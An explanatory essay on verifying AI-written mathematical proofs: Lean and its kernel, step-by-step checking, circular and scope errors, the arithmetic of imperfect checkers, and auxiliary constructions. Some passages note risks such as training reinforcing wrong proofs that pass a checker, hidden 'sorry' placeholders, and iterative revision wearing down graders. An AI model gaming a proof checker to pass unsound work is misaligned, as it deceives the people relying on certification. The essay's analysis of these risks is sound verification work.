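# Verifying AI-generated mathematical proofs by decomposing them into checkable steps

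## What it means to certify a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a theorem from axioms and from results that mathematicians already accept. Until recently, people wrote proofs and other people checked them by reading. AI systems now write proofs in large numbers too. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. According to *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), they include claims of full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Human referees cannot read at that pace. One response is to split each proof into steps and have a checker, which can be a program, a language model or a person, accept or reject each step.

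Certifying a proof means producing a certificate, a record that others can use to confirm that the proof is correct without trusting its author. A referee's approval is not a certificate, because readers have to trust the referee.

### Formal proofs and written proofs

Logicians have an exact definition of proof, which goes back about a hundred years to David Hilbert. In Nesterov's version (*Can AI truly prove anything?*, 2026), a proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. For example, if "n² is even" and "if n² is even, then n is even" are already in the sequence, "n is even" can be added. The last statement is the theorem. Other systems allow more rules, but all of them fix the rules in advance. *Formal Proof* (Harrison, 2008) defines a formal proof as one written in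 a precise artificial language that admits only a fixed repertoire of steps, usually designed so that a mechanical process can verify the result.

Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article in this form. Mathematicians publish written proofs, in ordinary prose and notation, that leave out most of the steps. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out that writers drop trivial algebra and elementary deductions to keep a proof readable. Bourbaki, the collective name of a group of French mathematicians, reckoned that even the tiniest proof at the start of set theory would need several hundred signs to formalise completely.

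According to a widely held view, a written proof is rigorous if and only if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, traces this view to Saunders Mac Lane's 1934 dissertation and to Bourbaki. The standard depends on what counts as routine. Harrison observes that whether an omission is a gap or a fair appeal to what readers know is partly subjective, and that mathematicians have only a vague consensus to settle it. Readers also miss plain errors. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for a decade before someone found the flaw, and Harrison quotes an author's account of a published paper in which a missing plus sign turned a sum into a product that the rest of the argument relied on.

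### The square root of 2 in prose and in Lean

The ancient Greeks knew that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. A written proof takes four sentences. Suppose √2 = n/m, with the fraction in lowest terms. Squaring gives 2m² = n², so n is even. Write n = 2k; then 2m² = 4k², so m² = 2k², and m is also even. But then 2 divides both n and m, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms.

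The code below gives the same argument in Lean, the proof assistant that AI developers use most. It condenses the proof in *My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026), a tutorial whose author had help from an AI coding tool, and leaves out the lines that load the library.

```
lemma even_base {a : ℕ} (ha : 2 ∣ a ^ 2) : 2 ∣ a :=
  Nat.prime_two.dvd_of_dvd_pow ha

theorem sqrt2_irrat (m n : ℕ) (lowest : Nat.Coprime m n) : 2 * m ^ 2 ≠ n ^ 2 := by
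  intro eqn
  have n_even : 2 ∣ n := even_base ⟨m ^ 2, eqn.symm⟩
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := n_even
  have half : m ^ 2 = 2 * k ^ 2 := by ring_nf at eqn ⊢; linarith
  have m_even : 2 ∣ m := even_base ⟨k ^ 2, half⟩
  exact Nat.not_coprime_of_dvd_of_dvd (by norm_num) m_even ⟨k, rfl⟩ lowest
```

The first lemma is "if 2 divides a², then 2 divides a" (∣ means "divides", and ℕ is the set of natural numbers). The prose version introduced this step with "so" and did not justify it. The lemma's proof only cites the library theorem that a prime dividing a power of a number also divides the number.

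The next block opens with the theorem that if two natural numbers m and n are coprime, meaning they share no factor greater than 1, then 2m² and n² are not equal. The name `lowest` stands for the assumption that m and n are coprime. The proof follows.

- `intro` assumes the opposite, that 2m² = n², and names this equation `eqn`.
- The line `n_even` applies the lemma to conclude that 2 divides n. The lemma needs to know that 2 divides n², so the line supplies m² as the other factor and `eqn.symm`, the equation read from right to left, as the evidence that n² = 2·m².
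- `obtain` takes the number k for which n = 2k, and puts 2k in place of n everywhere.
- The line `half` establishes that m² = 2k². `ring_nf` multiplies (2k)² out to 4k², and `linarith`, an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic, does the halving.
- The line `m_even` applies the lemma a second time, now with k² as the other factor: 2 divides m.
- The last line cites a library fact, that two numbers with a common divisor greater than 1 are not coprime. This contradicts `lowest`. `norm_num` confirms that 2 is greater than 1.

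When the tutorial's author deleted the lines proving that m is even, Lean stopped with an error because the last line refers to that fact by a name that was no longer defined. A human reading quickly might well have missed the same gap in the prose proof.

The formal theorem, however, is about natural numbers and mentions neither √2 nor fractions. Its label, `sqrt2_irrat`, has no effect on what Lean checks. The Lean community's official tutorial on the same example, *Elementary Number Theory*, says that a proof that √2 is irrational ought to be about √2 as a real number. It adds that even the step from integers to natural numbers, though obvious to any mathematician, takes some effort to prove formally.

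### What a proof assistant does

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is a proof assistant, software in which people, and now AI systems, write formal proofs and have them checked. Commands such as `linarith` and `obtain`, called tactics, are programs that build pieces of the proof in Lean's underlying logical language. Some tactics are elaborate, and anyone may write new ones. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic. A tactic with a bug may fail to produce a proof, or produce a bad one, but according to the Lean reference manual this does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel checks the tactic's output.

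A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong proof. One bug in its kernel is enough to make it unsound, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, mentions that Lean has had such a bug. A sound checker may still reject correct proofs, and one that rejected every proof would be sound but useless.

Proof assistants also come with libraries. Lean's is Mathlib, about two million lines of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed. By May 2025 it held more than 210,000 theorems, including the irrationality of √2, which it proves in one line. Without a library, every formal proof would have to start from the axioms.

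A Lean file can compile even when a proof is missing, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in its place and only issues a warning. The manual therefore recommends having Lean list the axioms on which a theorem depends. A hidden `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom, while the tutorial's proof about √2 depends only on Lean's three standard ones.

### Finding a proof and checking one

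Checking a proof in Hilbert's sense takes no insight. For each entry, a program checks whether it is an axiom and, if not, whether some pair of earlier entries yields it. The work grows modestly with the length of the proof. Finding a proof is harder. If ten moves are possible at every point, there are ten billion ways to make the first ten. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof of it exists.

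Mechanical checking can still require a lot of computing power and memory. When Buzzard's machine tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Finding and checking a proof also differ sharply only when the proof is complete in every detail. Whoever checks a written proof must supply the steps its author left out, and supplying a step means finding a small proof, so the checker needs some mathematical ability and may lack it.

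### Why certification matters for AI-generated proofs

Developers use checkers in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the good ones, so something must tell good from bad millions of times. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, an interview with de Moura, describes Lean as the scaffolding for a game that an AI could play. Its example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. A reward for the final answer alone can go to a lucky guess. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) instead bases the reward on formal checks of the reasoning, in logic puzzles told in words. In one puzzle, the base model mixed up the facts about two characters and so failed to prove anything about the question. The model trained on checked reasoning reached the right answer in four steps,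 all of which passed. A checker's mistakes are harmful here because training will strengthen any habit that earns the reward, including writing wrong proofs that pass.

Journals and readers need a way to filter proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find solutions to all ten of its problems would have cost roughly $2,000, and the effort of refereeing has not fallen in the same way. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, doubts that the existing publication system was designed for what may be coming. Human mathematicians make errors too. Tim Gehrunger, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), reports on a search for counterexamples to claims in unrefereed papers. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6 percent had an error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30 percent had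 one with a simple repair. Among 137 papers from August and September, the shares were 1.5 and 16 percent. Gehrunger says that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain part of the fall. A little under half of the papers in the OpenAI release came with Lean code, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of the others because of a sign error.

Certifying a proof as correct does not show that its result is worth attention. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which interests nobody. DeMillo and Lipton argue that scarce human attention was always the filter in mathematics, and no program adds to it.

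Certificates also give people a way to oversee systems with more mathematical knowledge than they have. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman borrows from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes the idea that deduction is a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a sceptic, who resists until compelled. A proof assistant automates the sceptic's role. If it cannot be fooled, someone who could never have found the proof, and might not follow it, can rely on the result after reading only the statement. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. As a precaution, it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class, whatever the model's intentions.

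### The argument for certification by steps

In all these uses, the unit being checked is a step, which is a part of a proof with stated premises, a stated conclusion and a justification. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) writes a step as a triple (P, c, π), for premises, conclusion and proof. In the example above, one step has the premises 2m² = n² and n = 2k and the conclusion "m² is even". Its justification is to substitute 2k for n and divide by 2. The argument for certifying a proof by checking such steps can be stated with four premises.

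1. If every step of a proof is correct, the proof is correct.
2. Every move in the proof is a step of a kind that a checker can judge.
3. The checker judges steps reliably.
4. The text that the checker reads means what the author claims to have proved.

Therefore, a proof that passes is certified.

Premise 1 is nearly a truism for Hilbert's sequences, because the definition specifies how entries connect. In looser formats, the connections must be checked separately. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* includes a case in which the base model correctly derived a fact but never used it to reach its answer.

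Premise 2 is less simple than it looks. "Write n = 2k" introduces a number that the theorem does not mention. This is harmless here because n is even, so k exists. But long proofs may depend on an auxiliary construction, meaning an object, definition or lemma brought in from outside the theorem, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a checker to judge that choosing that construction was correct.

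Two kinds of error bear on premise 3. A false acceptance passes a wrong step, which undermines the certificate, and a false alarm rejects a right one, which wastes effort. The checker's standard for correctness also matters. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), which studies language models as checkers of written proofs, uses grading rules that count a solution as correct if it would earn five points out of seven, so that a small, easily fixed computational mistake does not cause it to fail. This is sensible for marking an examination, but a proof that passes under such rules may still contain a false step.

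Premise 4 can fail even when every inference is correct. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never claimed that it did). The premise also covers two claims an author might make. If the author claims that the theorem is true, only the formal statement has to match the paper, but if the author claims that the written proof is correct, the formal proof has to follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof, and that successful compilation therefore gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

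There are two main kinds of checker, and each puts a different premise in doubt. One is a language model that reads the written proof in prose, one step at a time. *Pseudo-Formalization* gives a theoretical argument that, when a proof is cut into short steps with few dependencies, reading each step requires far less context than reading the whole proof. Premise 4 is comparatively safe here, because the model reads what the author wrote or a light rearrangement of it. Premise 3 is more doubtful, because the model has to fill in omitted reasoning and nothing guarantees that it does so correctly. *Strict Step-Level Verification* does not require steps down to the level of axioms, arguing that the proof would become far too long and the model's performance would suffer.

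The alternative is to have a kernel check code. Premise 3 is then about as secure as anything in software, and anyone with the file and enough memory can repeat the check. But someone, today usually an AI system, must first translate the mathematics into code. The kernel has no access to the original prose, so a person or another language model must judge whether the code matches it.

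## When correct steps add up to a correct proof

Correct steps make a correct proof only if they also fit together, so a proof can fail even when a reader checking one sentence at a time would accept nearly all of them. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of language models as graders of university-level proofs, found that the models treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". Claude Sonnet 4.5 praised the structure of one proof and gave it 0.9 out of 1, although the proof omitted a necessary assumption about connectivity.

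### Four conditions and a proof that they suffice

- Every step lists all its premises: the earlier conclusions, the assumptions and the known theorems that its justification uses.
- The dependency graph has no cycles. This is the diagram with an arrow from each step to every step whose conclusion it uses.
- Steps use assumptions only where they are in force. "Suppose n is even" covers a stretch of the proof, called its scope. Inside that stretch, a step may use whatever follows from the assumption. Outside it, only the conditional "if n is even, then …" remains available.
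- Every symbol keeps one meaning. If a proof chooses a number after fixing x, the number may change with x, and later steps must treat it that way.

The last step must also conclude with the theorem itself, assuming only the theorem's own hypotheses. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a separate error class for models that derive the wrong conclusion.

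We call a step correct if its conclusion is true for every choice of values that makes its listed premises true. We want to prove that each conclusion in the proof is true whenever the assumptions in force at that step are true.

The proof is by induction along the graph. Since there are no cycles, we can number the steps so that each uses only the conclusions of lower-numbered steps. Suppose the claim holds for all steps before step k, and consider any values of the symbols that make the assumptions in force at step k true. (A number that the proof has picked, such as the m in "n = 2m", has a value fixed in advance for each choice of the earlier symbols.) Suppose step k uses the conclusion of step j. If everything assumed at step j is still in force, that conclusion is true by the claim for step j, and it is still the same statement because no symbol has changed its meaning. If an assumption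 A has lapsed since step j, step k may use only "if A, then the conclusion of j", which is also true by the claim for step j. So all the premises of step k are true, and because the step is correct, its conclusion is true. The same argument covers the first step, which uses no earlier conclusions. At the last step only the theorem's hypotheses are in force, so the theorem follows.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* proposes a pseudo-formal format for proofs in prose. The format builds in two of these conditions: the graph must be acyclic, and scopes must be nested so that no step inherits assumptions from two parents.

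### Correct-looking steps that prove something false

A proof can be circular even if every inference in it is valid. Suppose a proof claims that any whole number n is even because n² is even, and that n² is even because n is even. Both inferences are valid, but each uses the conclusion of the other, and together they would show that 3 is even. We can't prove the steps true by induction, because neither can come first. In longer proofs, the circularity is harder to see. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), which classifies the errors in AI-written proofs, also counts an argument as circular if its hidden premise restates the conclusion in an equivalent form.

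A proof can go wrong by using an assumption outside the case it belongs to. Suppose a proof about a real number x shows that |x| = x in the case x ≥ 0, then reuses |x| = x in the case x < 0 to conclude that |x| < 0. The last inference is valid for its stated premises, |x| = x and x < 0, but |x| = x depends on the assumption x ≥ 0, which stopped applying when its case ended. This error is easy to spot in a three-line proof but harder to spot in a long one, where the case may have ended a page earlier without any mark in the prose.

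Take the claim that x² > 0 for every real number x. If x is positive, x² is a product of two positive numbers, so it is positive. If x is negative, x² is a product of two negative numbers, so it is also positive. Hence x² > 0 for every x. Both cases are correct, but the claim is false for x = 0. The final step relies on an unlisted, false premise that every real number is either positive or negative.

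The fourth failure is swapping the order of "for every" and "there is". Suppose a proof takes an arbitrary real number x, sets M = x + 1, and concludes that M is greater than every real number because x was arbitrary. No such M exists, because M + 1 is greater than M. The proof has shown only that for every x there is a greater number M, which may depend on x. The same mistake is much harder to spot in analysis. A function is continuous if, for every point x and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that moving x by less than δ changes the function's value by less than ε. Here δ may depend on x. A proof that then uses a single δ for all x has assumed uniform continuity, a stronger property that the function x² lacks on the real numbers.

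Missing premises may be the most common of these failures in AI-written proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that are "fluently wrong", where the fault is in a few unjustified claims that everything else depends on. The paper audited only eight proofs, a small sample, and attributed the failure of all eight to "premise smuggling".

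### Lamport's structured proofs

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed a format in which such failures are easier to see. He needed it for proofs that algorithms are correct, which are seldom deep but contain a great many details. As Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, recalls, with prose he could never be sure that he had not simply forgotten to check one. Lamport (1993), in *How to Write a Proof*, uses the irrationality of √2 as his example. In a shortened version, with the lemma that 2 divides a whenever it divides a², it looks like this:

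```
Theorem   No fraction n/m in lowest terms has (n/m)² = 2.
Assume    A1. n/m is a fraction in lowest terms
          A2. (n/m)² = 2
Prove     a contradiction

1. 2 divides n.
   1.1. n² = 2m².              By A2.
   1.2. Q.E.D.                 By 1.1 and the lemma.
2. 2 divides m.
   2.1. Pick k with n = 2k.    Such a k exists by 1.
   2.2. m² = 2k².              By A2 and 2.1.
   2.3. Q.E.D.                 By 2.2 and the lemma.
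3. Q.E.D.                      1 and 2 contradict A1.
```

Each step has a number and a proof, which is either a short justification or another numbered list. In the proof of step 2, the author may cite step 1 but not step 1.1, because step 1.1 might rest on an assumption made only for step 1. An author who picks an object must show that such an object exists. Every list ends with "Q.E.D.", which stands for the statement the list is meant to prove. In a proof by cases, the justification for that line must show that the cases cover every possibility.

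Lamport tried the format on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's *Calculus*, a textbook known for its rigour. The theorem is that a function with a positive derivative on an interval is increasing there. The proof begins by letting a and b be two points in the interval with a < b. This step is unjustified because Spivak's definition allows an interval with a single point or none. Spivak also doesn't explain why showing f(b) > f(a) for these points would establish the theorem. The first sentence can be repaired by writing "it suffices to assume" that a and b are such points. Writing out the next step in full revealed that the proof applies the Mean Value Theorem, which requires a continuous function, without noting that differentiable functions are continuous. Spivak's theorem is true and any mathematician could fill these gaps, but a checker that took the first sentence literally would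 be right to reject that sentence.

The format has also caught errors. Lamport once found a mistake in a textbook proof of the Schroeder-Bernstein theorem, a basic result about the sizes of sets. Some twenty years later he reread the proof and could find nothing wrong with it, but he found the mistake again within minutes of starting to restructure the proof. When he and Martín Abadi used the format to rewrite the proofs for a joint paper, they found a serious mistake in almost every one, although the theorems were correct.

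Lamport's estimate that about a third of published mathematics papers contain serious errors is based on limited data. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), he examined 84 reviews by one unusually careful reviewer, George Bergman, and judged that 28 reported a serious error. In 11 of those, a result was itself wrong. The papers were all in Bergman's field, and Lamport alone decided which errors were serious.

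### How fine the steps should be

Lamport's rule of thumb is to expand a proof until its lowest-level statements are obvious, then go one level deeper. He finds proofs easiest to read with about four to ten steps at each level. An author writing for experts can stop earlier, but one who wants to know whether the theorem is true should not, because people who already believe a statement overlook gaps in its proof.

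Language models also find more errors when they check smaller pieces of a proof. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) split proofs into chunks of a few lines and asked a model to examine one chunk at a time closely. This caught more errors than a single reading of the whole proof, and very small chunks worked best. Their most efficient method checks the whole proof first, then halves, then quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error, so it uses little compute on proofs with obvious mistakes.

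A piece of a proof can be too small to judge, though. *Pseudo-Formalization* reports that a model grading each original step in isolation did worse than the paper's full method, which shows the model a step's premises and the conclusions it relies on. Dividing a proof more finely also creates more steps, and each one is another chance for the model to flag a correct step as wrong.

### The arithmetic of imperfect checking

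Suppose a proof has 200 steps, all correct, and the checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct steps, independently of one another. The chance that all 200 pass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the checker flags this correct proof about 87 percent of the time. To flag it only 10 percent of the time, the checker would have to wrongly reject at most about one correct step in 1,900.

Errors by the author accumulate in the same way. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) calculate that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to fail than not. They suggest that mathematicians still trust long proofs partly because there are several routes to the same claim. At that error rate, a single chain of 200 steps fails 18 percent of the time, while two independent chains of 100 steps both fail less than 1 percent of the time. A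 second route gives more reason to believe the theorem, but any wrong step in the first still has to be fixed for that proof to be correct.

Suppose one of the 200 steps is wrong, and a checker misses a wrong step 10 percent of the time. A second checker with the same rates can help in different ways, depending on how we combine their verdicts and whether they make the same mistakes.

| Checking arrangement | Correct proof flagged | Wrong step missed |
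|---|---|---|
| One checker | 87% | 10% |
| Two independent checkers, either can reject a step | 98% | 1% |
| Two independent checkers, both must reject the same step | 2% | 19% |
| Two checkers that make exactly the same mistakes | 87% | 10% |

Huang and colleagues let any single check reject a proof. Majority voting hardly helped in their tests because it discards errors that only one check notices. If each check has a 30 percent chance of noticing an error, a majority of three notices it 22 percent of the time, while at least one of the three does so 66 percent of the time. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, their method raised the share of wrong solutions that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66 to 82 percent, and lowered the share of correct ones that it accepted from 92 to 85 percent. Part of that drop came from mistakes in the human grading. When Huang and colleagues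 reviewed 20 apparent false alarms by GPT-5, nine were critical errors that the graders had missed, nine were minor slips and only two were nonsense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense.

The 1 percent in the table assumes that the checkers miss wrong steps independently. If each checker misses a wrong step with probability m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability m² + ρm(1 − m). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models on a labelling task. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one, and the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. With m = 10 percent, a correlation of 0.39 would give a joint miss rate of 4.5 percent, but this is only a rough guide because the task did not involve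 proofs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so choosing two accurate checkers may make their misses less independent.

Running the same checker twice may add very little. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* reports that its three baseline checkers repeatedly passed the same invalid proofs, so the mistakes were not due to chance. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open problems. The system at first used one model, in separate calls, as both author and checker, and the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. A different model may do better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material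 found 43 percent of the errors, and replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised this to 57 percent. Two reviews by the outside model were not significantly worse than one from each, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

The risk of accepting a wrong proof grows with repeated attempts. If each wrong proof has a 10 percent chance of passing, a system that submits 20 independent wrong proofs gets at least one through 88 percent of the time. Revising a proof in response to the checker's objections is even riskier, because it removes the errors the checker can detect and leaves the others. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes graders that came to accept deeply flawed competition proofs almost completely after several rounds of such revision.

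None of these error rates applies to checking the proof's structure. Once an author has written out which steps each step cites, where each assumption holds and the order in which symbols are introduced, an ordinary program can find every circular argument, every use of an assumption outside its scope and every constant wrongly treated as independent of a variable. The checker must still judge whether each step lists all its premises and whether the proof lists all its cases, because these are mathematical questions. If the proof is written in prose, a person or model must also extract the citations and scopes, and the program may pass a circular argument if a citation is missed.

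## What an auxiliary construction is and how a checker handles it

Some lines of a proof, such as "Write n = 2k" in the proof about √2, are not conclusions drawn from earlier lines. They give a reason to doubt the second premise of the argument for certification, that every move in a proof is a kind of step a checker can judge.

### Definition and kinds

An auxiliary construction is an object, definition or lemma that a proof uses although the theorem can be stated without it. The term is most common in geometry. *GenesisGeo* (2025), which describes an AI system for geometry problems, applies it to any construction step that the proof needs but the problem's figure does not. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry system, finds which points a proof needs by removing points and rerunning its deduction program to see whether it can still prove the theorem. The result depends on the program's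 rules. A construction is therefore auxiliary to a particular proof, and another proof of the same theorem may not need it.

There are five main kinds.

- **A new object**, such as a number, a point or a function. The geometry solver in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) adds intersections, midpoints and reflections, among other points.
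- **A new definition.** A proof about whole numbers might call a number "good" if it is the sum of two squares, and then reason about good numbers.
- **An intermediate lemma**, such as "if 2 divides a², then 2 divides a".
- **A strengthened induction hypothesis.** A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for 1, and that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. Suppose we want to show that the first n odd numbers always add up to a perfect square. It doesn't help to know that the sum so far is some square or other. The stronger claim that the sum is exactly n² is easier to prove, because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².
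- **A witness or counterexample**, a particular object that settles a claim. The number 23 is a witness that there is a prime between 20 and 28. The number 40 is a counterexample to the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 41².

A checker can handle three of these without special difficulty. A lemma is a small theorem with its own proof. A strengthened induction hypothesis is also a statement, so the checker verifies the induction and confirms that the hypothesis implies the original claim. However the author found a witness or counterexample, the checker only has to confirm that it has the stated property, here by multiplying 41 by 41. New objects and new definitions are harder because the lines that introduce them are not statements.

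### Why "does this follow?" is the wrong question

Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of statements. Tanswell and Inglis, in *The Language of Proofs*, compared that definition with the wording of mathematical preprints. They identified the thirteen verbs that mathematicians most often use to give instructions in proofs, and found them significantly more often in proofs than in the surrounding text. They argue that a proof, like a recipe, tells the reader what to do.

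"Let D be the point where these two lines meet" is an instruction of this sort. It is neither true nor false, so it can't follow from the earlier lines or contradict them. A checker that tests whether every line follows may therefore reject all constructions, including legitimate ones, or accept them all because there is nothing to refute. Tanswell and Inglis cite David Pimm, who wrote about the language of mathematics classrooms and wondered who grants the permission when a text lets x be some number. In a correct proof, the permission comes from an earlier result that such an object exists.

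In *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008) point out that Euclid's proofs generally begin with a construction phase, which introduces all the objects, and only then draw conclusions. When Euclid writes "Let ac be bisected at e", modern editions cite Proposition 10 of Book I, which shows how to bisect any segment.

The word "let" can also introduce an assumption, which needs no justification. A proof about all natural numbers may begin "Let n be a natural number", and its conclusion will then hold for every such n. "Let k be a natural number with n = 2k" has the same form but is a claim that such a k exists. The checker has to work out which of the two the author meant.

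### New objects

The rule for introducing an object is existential elimination. Suppose we have proved that some x has the property P. We may then name such an object c, assume that c has the property P, and derive a conclusion Q. We may keep Q and drop the assumption, provided that c is fresh, meaning that it does not occur in P, in Q or in any other assumption behind the derivation. The rule is safe because the derivation uses nothing about c except P, so it would work for any object with that property, and at least one exists.

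Both conditions matter. Some whole numbers are even and some are odd, so "let k be an even number" and "let k be an odd number" are each legitimate on their own. But a proof that contains both, with the same k, implies that k is both even and odd, which is impossible.

Software can require proof that an object exists even when the proof using it is written in ordinary language. *Number Theory and Axiomatic Geometry in the Diproche System* (Carl, 2020) describes Diproche, a program that checks beginners' proofs written in a restricted form of German. When a student writes "Let n be a natural number such that n² = n + 1", Diproche extracts the implicit claim that such a number exists and sends it to an automated prover. No such number exists, so a sound prover cannot confirm the claim. One of Carl's sample proofs first concludes that there is a k with n = 2k, and then says "let k be a natural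 number with n = 2k". The Lean proof about √2 follows the same order. Its `obtain` line takes k from `n_even`, the proof that n is even, and without such a proof Lean would have nothing to take k from.

Avigad and colleagues give Euclidean geometry a complete set of such rules. In their formal system, E, every construction comes with a list of prerequisites and a list of properties that the new object is known to have. Three examples:

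| Construction | Prerequisites | Known afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Let L be the line through a and b | a and b are different points | a and b lie on L |
| Let a be the intersection of L and M | L and M meet in exactly one point | a lies on L and on M |
| Let a be a point on L between b and c | b and c are different points on L | a lies on L, between b and c |

Later steps may assume only what the right-hand column lists about the new point, and anything else about it needs a proof. Even Euclid left gaps by this standard. His Proposition 2 uses a construction that works only if a certain point lies inside a certain circle, and he doesn't show that it does. E requires a short argument for this.

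It is less clear which existence claims are obvious enough to go without proof. Avigad and colleagues chose their list to cover Euclid's practice and left a principled answer as an open problem. They once considered letting a proof introduce any point whose description is consistent with the figure so far. But checking consistency looked like a difficult combinatorial problem even for figures without circles, and with circles the rule would have allowed constructions that are far from obvious.

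### New definitions

A definition adds a term to the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two criteria that a definition should meet, eliminability and conservativeness. Eliminability requires every statement that uses the new term to be provably equivalent to one that does not. Conservativeness requires every statement in the old vocabulary that can be proved with the definition to be provable without it. Logicians call a theory enlarged in this way a conservative extension of the old one.

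Defining "x is G" as "x is greater than 3 and less than 10" meets both criteria, because anyone can replace "x is G" with the longer phrase. Defining it as "x is greater than y and less than 10" introduces a contradiction into ordinary arithmetic. The variable y is free, so the definition applies for every value of y. It therefore implies both that 5 is G (taking y = 0) and that 5 is not G (taking y = 7).

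Defining a name takes more care, because the author must first prove that exactly one object fits the definition. Suppose a proof defines r as *the* real number whose square is 4, so that r = x exactly when x² = 4. Both 2 and −2 fit, so r = 2 and r = −2, and therefore 2 = −2. The proof could safely have let r be *a* real number whose square is 4. This may change only one word in the prose, but it is existential elimination, which does not require uniqueness. Later steps could then rely on r² = 4 but not on r = 2.

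A definition can meet both criteria and still fail to express what its author meant. The fourth premise, which concerns the meaning of the text, covers that problem.

### A false proof that all triangles are isosceles

A proof can go wrong even when every object it constructs exists, if it uses a property that one of them lacks. The following well-known argument seems to show that the sides AB and AC are equal in any triangle ABC, which would make every triangle isosceles.

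1. Let D be the point where the bisector of the angle at A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC.
2. Drop perpendiculars from D to the lines AB and AC, and let E and F be their feet.
3. The triangles AED and AFD have right angles at E and F, equal angles at A and the side AD in common. They are therefore congruent, so AE = AF and DE = DF.
4. D lies on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so DB = DC. The right-angled triangles DEB and DFC thus have equal hypotenuses and a second pair of equal sides, so EB = FC.
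5. Hence AB = AE + EB = AF + FC = AC.

Take A = (0, 0), B = (6, 0) and C = (0, 2). The bisector at A is the line y = x, and the perpendicular bisector of BC is the line y = 3x − 8. They meet at D = (4, 4), so E = (4, 0) and F = (0, 4). The first four steps are correct for this triangle: AE and AF are both 4, DB and DC are both √20, and EB and FC are both 2. The first half of step 5 is correct too, since AB = 4 + 2 = 6. But F lies beyond C on the line from A, so AC is 4 − 2 = 2, where the proof has 4 + 2.

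Step 5 relies on the unstated claim that F lies between A and C. Whenever AB and AC differ, either this claim or the matching claim that E lies between A and B is false. AE and AF both equal (AB + AC)/2, which is less than the longer side and more than the shorter one, so the foot on the shorter side falls beyond the end of that side. A rough sketch that puts D inside the triangle makes this hard to see.

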